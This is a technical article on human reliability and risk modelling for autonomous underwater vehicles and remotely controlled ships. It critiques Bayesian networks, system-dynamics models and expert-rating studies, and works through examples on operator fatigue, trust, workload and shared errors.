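It is plausible that middling training leads to overreliance, because the operators have learned to use the vehicle but have not practised every situation that needs their attention. The row for reliability is harder to accept. Take operators with high experience and training who receive mediocre feedback. If the vehicle is highly reliable, their chance of adequate trust is

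0.3 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.38

With a vehicle of mediocre reliability, the first term becomes 0.3 × 0.90 and the chance rises to 0.63. The network treats high reliability as making overreliance more likely, but does not account for whether the operators' reliance matches the vehicle's reliability. Yet relying heavily on a machine that rarely fails may be well-calibrated trust.

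Giving distrust and overreliance the same effect also hides whether needless or missed takeovers are more likely. Thieme and Utne acknowledge that trust needs a more refined method.

### The REMUS 100 case

Thieme and Utne applied the network to a REMUS 100, an underwater vehicle that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology uses for surveys and research in the fjords. They placed it at level 7, with one vehicle per operator and 12-hour shifts. In the network, 12-hour shifts rank as the best pattern. This ranking follows Akhtar and Utne's fatigue study and depends on crew numbers changing with the schedule.

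Much of the human data came from two operators, who had rated SPAR-H factors for six possible errors, such as failing to detect unexpected behaviour. Because SPAR-H combines experience with training, both variables received the same probabilities: 67 per cent low, 25 per cent intermediate and 8 per cent high. Half the weight of operator performance therefore depends on one set of ratings, made when the laboratory had completed only 12 missions. Thieme and Utne advise treating the results with care.

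The network gives a 28.5 per cent chance of inadequate collaboration. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published tables, which shows where the figure comes from. The operators' side alone has a 42.9 per cent chance of an inadequate result and the vehicle's side 20.7 per cent. At level 7 their weights are 0.35 and 0.65, so

0.35 × 0.429 + 0.65 × 0.207 = 0.285

The chance of adequate collaboration rises from 71.5 to 95.1 per cent when all the adjustable inputs are in their best states, and falls to 23.4 per cent when all are in their worst. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

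| Input | Change in the chance of adequate collaboration, worst state | Change, best state |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the vehicle's functions | about −19 points | +7.1 points |
| Vehicle's situation awareness | about −21 points | +4.4 points |
| Operators' training | −2.5 points | +5.8 points |
| Operators' experience | −2.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Communication between operators | −0.2 points | 0 |

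Thieme and Utne report the two largest reductions only as "more than 25 %". The published tables show falls of 19 and 21 percentage points from a starting value of 71.5, so these appear to be relative reductions, unlike their other figures. Training and experience have little room to get worse because the operators' ratings were already mostly low.

The reliability input is also a guess. An earlier study found that 14.8 per cent of REMUS 100 missions ended early but did not give the exact reasons. Thieme and Utne assumed that reliability was mostly mediocre. If unreliable functions caused all the early endings, reliability would be about 85 per cent, well inside the "low" category, and the chance of adequate collaboration would be about 53 per cent.

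Better reliability also makes overreliance more likely in the network. Setting reliability to its best state lowers the chance of adequate trust from about 31 to 17 per cent. But this lowers the final result by only about 0.2 points, because averaging dilutes the effect at each step from trust to awareness to operator performance to collaboration. An analyst worried about overreliance could therefore easily conclude from this network that it hardly matters.

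### The operator's fixed weight

The last step of the calculation limits what any human variable can do. If w is the operator's weight, H is the chance of an inadequate result judged by the operators alone, and V is the same chance judged by the vehicle alone, then the chance of inadequate collaboration is

P = w × H + (1 − w) × V

Thieme and Utne set H at 0.90 for low operator performance, 0.10 for medium and 0.01 for high. Replacing the worst operator with the best therefore changes P by at most (0.90 − 0.01) × w, or 0.89w. The level of autonomy alone determines w, which falls by 0.10 with each level.

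| Level of autonomy | Operator's weight | Largest change from the operator | Largest change from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

Single variables have much less effect. Moving fatigue from high to low changes the chance of low operator performance by 0.5 × 1/12. At level 7, this changes the final result by 0.5 × 1/12 × 0.89 × 0.35, or about 0.013. Replacing bad trust with adequate trust also changes the final result by about 0.013. No evidence about an exhausted operator can increase either effect unless the analyst changes the templates or the weights.

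A weighted average is reasonable for some work, such as a survey, where the operators and the vehicle both contribute to a good result and a more autonomous vehicle does more. The operators of an underwater vehicle also have few ways to rescue it because they cannot steer it.

But a weighted average does not suit a system whose operator is the last barrier, because it barely reflects the operator's ability to take over. Suppose a level 10 ferry performs badly and its operator is excellent. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.90, or about an 86 per cent chance of an inadequate result. If the operator could take over whenever the ferry failed, and missed only 1 per cent of those failures, the chance of an uncorrected failure would be 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent.

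The weighted average also understates the harm of losing a good operator. With the same takeover arrangement, an operator who missed 90 per cent of failures would leave 81 per cent uncorrected, compared with 0.9 per cent for the good operator. Yet the weighted average would rise only from about 86 to 90 per cent. A ferry company that used this average would see little reason to spend money on its operators, and even less as its ferries moved towards full autonomy.

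For the ferry, the analyst should use the level of autonomy to decide which tasks the operator has, then estimate the chance of failure at each one. An earlier network, in *Risk modeling of autonomous underwater vehicle operation focusing on the human operator* (Thieme, Utne and Schjølberg, 2015), is closer to this approach. It estimates how likely operators are to succeed in monitoring a mission, including when the vehicle does not detect a fault. The factors that influence this estimate include trust, extra workload, time delay and lost status messages. An analyst could multiply the chance that the machine misses a fault by the chance that the operator also misses it, as long as the second figure comes from situations in which the machine has already missed a fault.

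### What the network leaves out

Thieme and Utne left out operators' personalities and most of fitness for duty because they found little research on either for this kind of work. Their model includes fatigue, which is part of fitness for duty, but leaves out other parts, such as illness. They treated operators' confidence in their own abilities as part of experience. They also left out how risky operators think the task is, partly because research links this to choosing between automation and manual control, and operators of these vehicles don't have that choice.

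The network also leaves out direct effects of weather. Thieme and Utne accept that weather will affect operators on a ship, where rough seas can make them ill, but consider the effect minor for operators on shore. Weather also affects the vehicle, so a complete model would need one weather variable with arrows to both the operator and the vehicle. Without it, the analyst would treat an operator's seasickness and problems with the vehicle as unrelated, although the same storm could cause both.

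The model also omits boredom. In the model, "low" is always the best state for workload, and a higher level of autonomy makes low workload more likely. Having little to do therefore slightly benefits the operator of a level 10 vehicle, although experiments on vigilance and automation suggest that such an operator may be badly prepared for a breakdown.

The network's predictions have not been tested against data. Thieme and Utne had logs of nine REMUS 100 missions, one of which the operators aborted because of a thruster failure, but nobody had documented the circumstances. Instead, they compared the network's structure with published models and checked that the network behaved as they expected.

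One of those checks is circular. Thieme and Utne take some confidence from the finding that the vehicle's reliability and awareness matter most at a high level of autonomy, but they had given the vehicle 65 per cent of the weight at that level, so that result was bound to follow. They recommend simulator studies to test the weights. A useful study would vary the operator's skill at several levels of autonomy and measure whether the effect of skill shrinks as autonomy rises, as the formula implies.

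### Why trust and workload cannot form a loop

Trust and workload affect each other. According to Thieme and Utne, busy operators tend to rely on the machine too much, while operators who distrust it check it more often and become busier. A Bayesian network cannot include arrows in both directions between trust and workload, because it calculates the probability of each combination of states by multiplying one probability for each variable, given the variables whose arrows point to it. This works only if no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

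A small invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the chance of bad trust is 0.6 with high workload and 0.2 with low workload. Suppose also that the chance of high workload is 0.7 with bad trust and 0.3 with adequate trust. Multiplying the probabilities gives

bad trust, high workload: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

bad trust, low workload: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

adequate trust, high workload: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

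adequate trust, low workload: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

These add up to 1.16, which is impossible for four outcomes that cover every case.

Where two variables influence each other, Thieme and Utne kept the direction mentioned more often in the literature. This rule is practical, but the number of mentions is a poor guide to which effect is stronger. For trust and workload, they kept the arrow from workload to trust in their text but left it out of their list of influences on trust, so neither direction enters the calculation.

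A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the problem by using a separate copy of each variable for each time step. Trust at 9:00 can affect workload at 9:05, which affects trust at 9:10, and no arrow runs backwards in time. With the figures above, an operator who starts with adequate trust has a 0.32 chance of bad trust after one round. That chance rises to 0.37 after two rounds and settles at 0.38.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, used this approach to model operators' situation awareness in nuclear control rooms. They drew on 212 reports of operating events in China, included 11 performance shaping factors, and identified training quality and stress as the main drivers of declining awareness. These reports, like Akhtar and Utne's grounding reports, leave out the shifts on which nothing went wrong.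 Chen and colleagues also ran simulator experiments, which could help fill that gap.

Simulation is another option. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models people whose trust changes as they watch robots succeed or fail. Their trust affects how willing they are to work with the robots, and their stress builds up with workload and makes them perform worse. A simulation can include any number of loops, but each loop needs its own evidence.

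### Experience in an Antarctic team

*Human Error in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Deployment*, by Loh, Brito and colleagues, models a feedback loop that takes years. It concerns the team that operates *nupiri muka*, the University of Tasmania's vehicle for research under Antarctic ice. Only two of the team's four members had worked under Antarctic ice before. Inexperienced people make more errors, so the university may decide not to deploy the vehicle. The team then gains less experience and forgets more of what it knows.

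Loh and colleagues used system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities build up and drain away over time. If u is the share of the year that the vehicle spends in the Antarctic, each team member gains 3u years of experience per year and loses 1 − 3u through lack of practice. The factor of 3 allows for planning and preparation. Leaving aside hiring and departures, the net change per person is

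3u − (1 − 3u) = 6u − 1

Experience therefore holds steady when u is one-sixth, or two months a year, which is the simulation's starting value. Each person gains a year of experience per year at the target of four months, and loses a year of it per year if the vehicle stays at home.

The number of incidents caused by human error, I, depends on the team's average experience in years, E. With the values from the team's interviews and the modellers' assumptions, the yearly change in I is

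2 − 0.8 × E × (I − 5)

If E stays constant, I settles at 5 + 2.5 ÷ E. A team with an average of one year's experience ends up with 7.5 incidents, while one with two months' experience ends up with 20. The university starts to cut deployments above 20 incidents, so a team whose average experience falls below two months can become trapped.

The main simulation starts with 30 incidents and stays above the limit for seven months. The university sends the vehicle out less, and the team loses experience into the second year. The team then recovers through practice and training, and incidents fall towards five. When new recruits have no relevant experience instead of one year, the team's average experience drops to zero by the third year and the programme ends early. Recruits with two years' experience reduce incidents the most, followed by regular training between deployments.

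More surprisingly, when Loh and colleagues lowered the limit on incidents by 20 per cent, the team deployed the vehicle less, learned less and had more incidents in the long run. When they raised the limit by 20 per cent, incidents fell after the first year. They warn against simply recommending a greater appetite for risk. Another reason for caution is that, in their equations, the number of incidents does not depend on how often the team uses the vehicle, so extra deployments add experience without adding opportunities for error. In reality, an inexperienced team could lose the vehicle on one of those deployments.

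Like Thieme and Utne, Loh and colleagues had little data to test their model, because the university had received the vehicle only in 2017. They checked the units, tried extreme inputs and compared the results with experts' opinions. Their model also produces a single curve for each scenario, without probabilities.

The two models cover different time scales and could be used together. Loh and colleagues include hiring, departures and forgetting but not fatigue, workload or trust, so their model cannot help assess an individual mission. Thieme and Utne's network can, but it treats experience as a fixed input. A ferry company could use a model like Loh and colleagues' to predict its operators' experience two years after a staffing change, then enter the result in a network like Thieme and Utne's.

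### Operators in other marine networks

Hegde and colleagues built a network for underwater inspection, maintenance and repair, described in *A Bayesian approach to risk modeling of autonomous subsea intervention operations* (2018). Its main categories are technical, organisational and operational, so human variables have to fit within these. Industry experts supplied the probabilities in a workshop, and the researchers tried it on five scenarios.

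Hegde and colleagues calculate the chance that an operation ends in an abort, which makes human variables harder to interpret because aborting is often the right decision. An alert operator who notices a fault may be more likely to abort and less likely to lose the vehicle, so the same improvement in alertness could look bad in a network that predicts aborts and good in one that predicts losses. Thieme and Utne's final variable avoids this problem, but it is vaguer and harder to check against records.

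*Risk Assessment of an Autonomous Underwater Snake Robot in Confined Operations* (2025) represents the human operator with one variable, "failure of operator intervention". The robot, Eely, is jointed and can bend to enter wrecks and caves. The paper's network treats remote control as a backup to autonomous control. This structure suits a last barrier better than a weighted average does. If autonomous control fails, the chance of losing Eely is 0.75 when remote control works and 1 when it fails too. If autonomous control works, a failure of remote control raises the chance of loss only from 0 to 0.1.

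The operator still has almost no influence in the model. Failing to intervene raises the chance that remote control fails by at most 0.10. Even after autonomous control has failed, this changes the chance of losing Eely by at most 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points. When the communication system works and the environment is simple, remote control has a 1 per cent chance of failing whether or not the operator intervenes, which is hard to believe of a system that needs an operator. According to the paper, the variable needs development, which would require more data on human and organisational factors.

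*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), which Utne also co-authored, describes no input at all for an operator's condition. Its network serves a different purpose, which is to help an autonomous ship choose a route. It estimates the risk of collision and grounding at thousands of possible points, using information such as water depth and the distance to other ships. An operator's training is the same on every route, so including it might not change which route is best.

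An operator's availability could change the ship's planned route or speed. The planner already predicts when the ship will reach each point, and a control room could predict when its operators will be busy with other ships or changing shifts. If nobody will be free to take over when the ship reaches a narrow channel, the planner could choose a wider channel or slow the ship down until somebody is free.

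## How the choice of variables changes the safety conclusion

Published studies of remotely controlled ships disagree about which human problem a company should fix first. Some rank the operator's physical and mental condition highest, while others emphasise failed handovers or excessive workload. The ships are broadly similar, but the researchers chose different variables, scored them differently and used different evidence.

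### Six studies of remotely controlled ships

*On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels* (Wróbel, Gil and Chae, 2021) draws on questionnaires from 32 people who had worked on autonomous ships. The questionnaire used a scheme that sorts the causes of accidents into 21 categories on five levels, from gaps in the law down to operators' unsafe acts. Respondents used 75 sliders to rate how strongly each category influences those on the level below. The two categories that stood out were the condition of the operators and managers' failure to correct problems they already know about.

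The sliders measured how strong an influence was, not how often it occurred, so a rare condition could score as high as a common one. Respondents could also mark an influence as reducing errors, but the analysis ignored the direction. Respondents disagreed widely. For example, their ratings of how much operators' condition influences mistakes in unfamiliar situations averaged 49 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 31.

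Li and Yuen (2024), in *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships*, used a related scheme with 31 factors in ten categories. The experts they surveyed considered adverse mental states and adverse cognitive states the most threatening. This result is closer to that of Wróbel and colleagues than it appears, because Wróbel and colleagues put operators' mental state, physical state and personal limitations in a single category. A category that broad is also more likely to rank first.

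In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that poor interaction between people and computers is pivotal, and that designers should make control room displays clearer. They had experts rate 14 errors by frequency, severity and the chance that nobody notices them. On a scale of 0 to 100, uncoordinated interaction with the system and failed handover scored 70, inexperience and misjudgement in emergencies scored 61, and confusing information on the screen scored 53. Fatigue could not appear in this ranking because the list contains only errors, not the conditions that lead to them.

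*Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, published in January 2026, shows how much the choice of variables matters. It shares several authors with the Zhou study and examines the same type of ship, with a small crew aboard and an operator ashore. With the help of five experts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced 27 unsafe actions by operators and machines to 42 causal factors. This time the factors included the operator's condition, which was one of the three that recurred most often in the most dangerous cases, along with unclear division of tasks and failure of the equipment that connects the operator to the ship. But the study assigns no probabilities, and a factor that could contribute to almost any unsafe action will recur often even if its effect is weak.

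The other two studies calculated probabilities. Sezer, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, estimated that the operator of a ship with no seafarers aboard has a reliability of 0.888. Liu and Che (2026), in *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload*, modelled a ship on a collision course with another vessel. They used a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures. The ship fails to avoid the collision in 1.06 per cent of encounters when the model leaves out mental workload (1.09 per cent if calculated from the paper's intermediate figures) and in 4.98 per cent when the model includes it.

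| Study | Evidence | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wróbel and colleagues | 32 questionnaires | 21 categories of cause | Operators' condition, and known problems left uncorrected |
| Li and Yuen | Expert questionnaires | 31 factors in ten categories | Adverse mental and cognitive states |
| Zhou and colleagues | Expert ratings | 14 errors | Poor coordination with the system and failed handover |
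| Zhang and colleagues | Five experts | 42 causal factors | Operators' condition, task allocation and equipment failure |
| Sezer and colleagues | Expert judgement in a human reliability method | The operator's working conditions | Reliability of 0.888 |
| Liu and Che | Published failure rates, a human reliability method and assumed workload effects | Collisions with and without workload | Workload raises the risk nearly fivefold |

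### Variables that are missing

A model can give the right total risk and still lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ferry operator misses 2 per cent of takeovers when rested and 20 per cent when fatigued, and is fatigued on one shift in five. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent. The company measures this rate correctly, but its model has variables only for alarm quality and training. A clearer alarm would reduce the rate to 4.2 per cent and extra training to 5 per cent, so the analyst recommends the alarm. Preventing fatigue would reduce the rate to 2 per cent, but the analyst can't learn this from the model because it omits fatigue.

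Few human reliability studies in shipping have taken fatigue into account, according to *The Evaluation of Seafarer Fatigue as a Performance-Shaping Factor*. For that paper, 52 ship's masters and officers chose 15 leading influences on fatigue from an IMO list of 43, and the researchers then ranked the 15. The shortlist kept the task manageable but excluded the other 28 influences from the ranking.

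Adding workload let Liu and Che recommend an order in which overloaded operators should drop tasks, a recommendation their simpler model could not support. Under manual control, for example, the operator would drop checking the new route with the traffic service ashore before dropping communication about the other ship. In the model, the best order reduces the collision probability from 4.98 to 2.87 per cent.

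Their model scores each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech and movement, and assumes that performance declines when the total exceeds 25. Routine monitoring scores 20.6, so the chance of failing to detect the other ship is 0.069 per cent whether or not the model includes workload. Like the network for underwater vehicles, this model leaves out boredom. The operator normally supervises six ships, but the score counts only the tasks for the one in danger, so the model cannot show whether a company should assign fewer ships to each operator.

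The size of the workload effect is also doubtful. Manual control has a workload score of 41.6 because Liu and Che add up the scores for switching modes, reading the screens, talking to other people, planning a route and typing it in. None of these tasks scores more than about 10 on its own. If the operator does them one after another, the load stays below 25 and the predicted increase in risk disappears. Liu and Che also assumed the figures that convert overload into errors. Including workload in the model shows that it might be worth reducing, but measurements are needed to find out how much this would lower the risk.

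### Causes counted twice

Overlapping variables can exaggerate a risk. *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis* (Park, Jung and Kim, 2019) gives the example of a complex task that creates a high workload. An analyst who rates complexity and workload separately may count the effect of complexity twice.

Suppose that in trials of the ferry, operators miss 1 per cent of takeovers in open water and 5 per cent in crowded water, so an analyst gives complexity an error multiplier of 5. If the analyst then applies another multiplier of 5 because crowded water is also stressful, the predicted miss rate rises to 25 per cent. This counts stress twice, because the operators in the crowded-water trials were already under that stress when they missed 5 per cent of takeovers.

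Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, propose a correction for SPAR-H. They assume that the cases behind a complexity multiplier of 5 were also more stressful than usual, so part of the 5 belongs to stress. If r is the correlation between the two factors and N is the original multiplier, the corrected multiplier x satisfies

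x × (1 + r × (x − 1)) = N

The second term is the average stress multiplier when the complexity multiplier is x. With r = 0.588 and N = 5, x is 2.59 and the stress term is 1.93, which gives a product of 5. When complexity and stress are both at their worst, the combined multiplier is 2.59 × 2.59 = 6.7 instead of 25.

The correction's accuracy depends on the data behind the SPAR-H multipliers. Takao and colleagues point out that these multipliers come from an older method whose data have an unclear origin, so nobody knows how stressful the original cases were. If the complexity multiplier already excluded stress, the correction would make the risk look too low.

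The correlation of 0.588 is from Park and colleagues, who reviewed reports on 222 unplanned shutdowns and similar events at Korean nuclear plants. Operators had made errors in 64 of these. For each event, the researchers recorded which SPAR-H factors had contributed to errors. The two highest correlations, between available time and stress and between procedures and experience, were both 0.65. The first is close to the 0.67 that Boring found in American reports.

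The second correlation, between procedures and experience, is misleading. The published figures are consistent only if the calculation covers all 222 events, including 158 without any operator error. Every factor counts as absent in those 158 events, which makes any two factors look related. In the 64 events with errors, procedures contributed to 47 and experience to 40. The published correlation implies that both contributed to 31, but about 29 would be expected by chance. Within these 64 events, the correlation between procedures and experience is only about 0.12, while the one between time and stress is still about 0.60.

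These reports, like the grounding reports, leave out ordinary work, so neither set of correlations shows how often time pressure and stress occur together on a normal shift.

Park and colleagues also measured factors directly in 36 simulator sessions with six crews. Workload and situation awareness had a correlation of −0.55. Some of this correlation probably comes from how they measured awareness. They used SART, a self-rating method whose standard score subtracts the demand on the operator's attention. A demanding session therefore lowers the awareness score even if the operator understands the situation perfectly. An analyst who included both this score and workload in a model would partly count demand twice.

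Splitting a cause into several overlapping entries can push it down a ranking. If experts divide 100 points among the causes of missed takeovers, they might give fatigue 30 and poor displays 25. If the list replaces fatigue with short sleep, night work and long shifts, each might get 10 points, and poor displays would come first. Analysts should therefore add up the points for related entries before comparing them with other causes.

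### Results that hide their causes

The highest-rated error in the study by Zhou and colleagues, uncoordinated interaction and failed handover, describes what went wrong but not why. A handover can fail because the operator is half asleep, has never practised one, does not understand what the machine is doing or cannot find the right information on the screen. The clearer displays the study recommends would help mainly with the last two causes.

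Suppose a company has records of 50 collisions, and 40 of them followed a failed handover. The operator was fatigued in 24 of the 40 and had a confusing display in 10. A model with "failed handover" as an input would rank it first, since it preceded 80 per cent of the collisions. The company might then buy new displays, because handovers involve a screen. If the model treated fatigue and display quality as causes of failed handovers, the company would know to examine its shift schedules. Before blaming fatigue for all 24 failures, it would also need to know how often operators were fatigued in successful handovers.

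Failed handovers still belong in the model, as a link between these causes and the collision. They happen more often than collisions, so a company can use them to check whether a remedy is working long before it has enough collisions to compare.

### Two operators who share their fatigue

An average can be accurate for each operator and badly wrong for two of them together. Take the invented operator from the earlier example, who fails 2 per cent of the time when rested and 20 per cent when fatigued, and is fatigued on one shift in five. The company adds a second operator with the same figures, and a collision now requires both to fail. If the analyst averages over fatigue first and treats the operators as independent, the calculation is

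each operator fails: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056

both fail: 0.056 × 0.056 = 0.0031, or 0.31 per cent

But suppose they work the same shifts and are always fatigued at the same time. If nothing else links their errors, the analyst should work out the chance for rested and fatigued shifts separately, then average:

both fail: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0083, or 0.83 per cent

The true risk is more than two and a half times the first estimate. When one operator fails, there is a 71 per cent chance that the shift is a fatigued one, so the other operator's chance of failing rises from 5.6 to about 15 per cent. With a third operator on the same shifts, the first method would underestimate the risk by a factor of nine.

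The mistake can also reverse the company's choice between halving the number of fatigued shifts and staggering the shifts so that one operator's fatigue is unrelated to the other's.

| Change | Both fail, if the model averages first | Both fail, if the model includes shared fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31% | 0.83% |
| Half as many fatigued shifts | 0.14% | 0.44% |
| Staggered shifts | 0.31% | 0.31% |

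Staggering the shifts has no benefit in the model that averages first, but it is the better of the two remedies in the model with shared fatigue.

One operator's successive errors can be linked in the same way. Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, modelled a 2002 steam generator leak at a Korean nuclear plant. In the model, stress from one task affects later tasks even if the first one succeeded, and fatigue builds up until a new shift takes over. Stress from the first four tasks fades within about four and a half hours, so it does not affect the fifth, which starts about ten hours into the event. The timing depends on equations adapted from biology experiments, so it is a rough guide at best. A ferry company could run two takeovers close together in a simulator to test whether a difficult one makes the next more likely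 to fail.

A model designed to include dependence between errors can still lose some of it when probabilities are averaged. Liu and Che assume that overloaded operators either attempt every task and do them all worse, or drop some tasks. While assessing the ship's proposed manoeuvre, an operator has an 80 per cent chance of attempting every task, which raises the chance of a misjudgement from 1 to about 1.55 per cent. Liu and Che average the probabilities for the two responses and enter the result, 1.44 per cent, in the fault tree, where the misjudgement is independent of the operator's other errors in that stage. But by their own account, an operator who attempts every task is more prone to all of these errors at once. Calculating the tree once for each response and then averaging the results would preserve this dependence.

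### Analysts who disagree about the same task

Analysts can produce very different estimates for the same task. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy gave 15 teams the same nuclear plant tasks to analyse. Their estimates often differed by a factor of ten or more, even among teams that used the same method. Much of the variation arose before any calculation, because the teams broke the tasks down differently and identified different possible errors.

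Later benchmark studies compared analysts' predictions with what operators did. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC published in 2014, analysts predicted, without knowing the results, how licensed crews would handle simulated accidents at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Again, estimates for the same task could differ by more than a factor of ten. In a follow-up study at an American plant's simulator, more than one team used each method, and the results depended on the team as well as the method.

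These studies were better at testing whether analysts could tell hard tasks from easy ones than at testing the failure probabilities they predicted. Fourteen crews took part in one set of simulated accidents at Halden. Even if all 14 succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent, so the result cannot show whether a prediction of 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent is more accurate.

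For the ferry, this kind of disagreement could determine whether a regulator approves it. In the first section's example, the ferry needs help once in 1,000 crossings. If one analyst puts the chance of a miss at 0.01 and another at 0.10, they will predict 1 and 10 collisions per 100,000 crossings. The ferry would meet a limit of 3 only under the first estimate. It would help if two teams worked separately and then compared their lists of errors before their numbers, since differences in the lists are easier to discuss and correct.

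### Where the numbers come from

Expert judgement is often the only evidence about a ship that nobody has built. Experts are good at identifying what could go wrong, especially if some of them have done similar work, but they are less reliable at estimating small probabilities. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are opinions and may be unrepresentative because of the small number of specialists. Asking more experts would give a more precise average but would not correct a mistaken belief that most of them share. An analyst can test experts by including questions with known answers, such as how many operators responded within 20 seconds in the company's last drill.

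Researchers can measure the effect of a condition in a simulator by changing it and keeping everything else the same, as Cheng and colleagues did with the time available to take over the ferry. But they cannot learn from the simulator how often the condition occurs in practice, because they decide how often it occurs in the sessions. In the simulator sessions run by Park and colleagues, available time and task complexity had a correlation of 0.39. This partly reflects the accidents and time limits they chose, so an analyst should not assume that the same correlation exists in a real control room.

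A company can use operating records such as shift logs to find out how often its operators work at night after little sleep, even if it has never had a collision. Records are much weaker evidence of causes, because they depend on what investigators looked for. Fitness for duty, which includes fatigue, contributed to only 6 per cent of the Korean events with operator errors, while Akhtar found fatigue in 41 per cent of ship groundings. Ships' officers may well be more tired than plant operators, but investigators in the two industries may also have asked different questions.

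Real failures are also too rare to measure everything from records. To be 95 per cent confident that operators miss fewer than 1 per cent of takeovers, a company would need about 300 independent takeovers without a miss. In an earlier invented example, the ferry's software silently misses a kayak once in 50,000 crossings, so collecting 300 cases would take 15 million crossings. Operators could face 300 simulated cases in a few weeks. But 30 cases from each of ten operators would be weaker evidence than one case from each of 300, because one person's results tend to be similar.

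It therefore makes sense to take different parts of the model from different sources. In the shared-fatigue example, simulator sessions with rested and tired operators could supply the 2 and 20 per cent figures, and shift and sleep records could supply the figure of one shift in five. Experts could suggest what else the two operators share, such as a faulty screen or misleading training, which may not show up in the simulator or the records.

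### What each kind of model can support

A model that is too uncertain to state the risk of a collision may still be good enough to choose between two remedies.

| Kind of model | Ranking remedies | Comparing designs | Stating an absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking or list of causal factors | Suggests what to investigate first | Only if the experts assessed each design | No |
| Calculation with assumed or borrowed probabilities | Yes, if the order survives plausible changes to them | Yes, if the uncertain figures affect both designs in the same way | No |
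| Calculation with probabilities measured on the system | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the tested conditions and with a range |

To rank remedies, an analyst needs to know how much risk each one would remove. Liu and Che rank failures by Birnbaum importance, which is the increase in collision probability when a failure goes from impossible to certain. When the ship proposes its own manoeuvre and the model includes workload, a steering gear failure scores 0.96 and a failure to collect necessary data scores 0.79. But the steering gear fails only 0.078 per cent of the time, while data collection fails 3.2 per cent of the time. Multiplying each score by the failure's probability gives the most that a remedy could reduce the collision probability, which is about 0.07 percentage points for the steering gear and 2.5 for data collection.

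The same calculation shows that adding a human variable to the model can change the value of a technical remedy. Without workload in the model, data collection has an importance of only 0.14, so perfecting it would reduce the collision probability by about 0.4 points. When workload is added, operators are less likely to catch errors caused by bad data, so better sensors become more than five times as valuable.

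The ranking of two options can stay the same even when an input is very uncertain. In the shared-fatigue example, staggering the shifts is better than halving the number of fatigued shifts as long as fatigued operators miss more than about 9 per cent of takeovers, so the company does not need to know whether they miss 15 or 30 per cent. If sleep research suggested a range of 5 to 30 per cent, however, the company would need better measurements before choosing on this basis. For each close decision, it helps to calculate how much an uncertain number would have to change to alter the ranking. In a network with fixed weights, like the one for underwater vehicles, the analyst should vary the weights as well as the inputs.

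Comparing designs is easier when they share most of their uncertainty. Suppose an analyst's estimates of human error are all three times too high. If the estimates are 6 per cent with one display and 3 per cent with another, the true figures are 2 and 1 per cent, and the second display still halves the errors. A mistake does not cancel out if it affects only one design, as when an analyst counts workload twice for a display with many windows and once for a simpler one. The model also needs a variable for every important difference between the designs, or the comparison will leave that difference out.

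Estimating an absolute risk requires much more information. The reliability of 0.888 from Sezer and colleagues means that the operator fails 11.2 per cent of the time, but to use this figure an analyst must know which task it covers and for how long. An operation with twelve steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, would fail 11.4 per cent of the time. An analyst who took 11.2 per cent as the chance of failure at a single step would overestimate that step's risk about elevenfold.

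The method behind the figure, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), also allows a wide range of values. It classifies how much control the operator has over the situation and assigns an interval of error probabilities to each class. In the original method, an operator who mostly reacts to whatever is most noticeable has an error probability between 0.01 and 0.5. That interval includes 0.112, but also values ten times lower and four times higher. Sezer and colleagues used a Bayesian network and a technique for combining uncertain expert opinions to get a single figure, but its three decimal places come from the calculation rather than the evidence. For a safety case, the company should give the range, define the task, and state the conditions under which it measured the operators.
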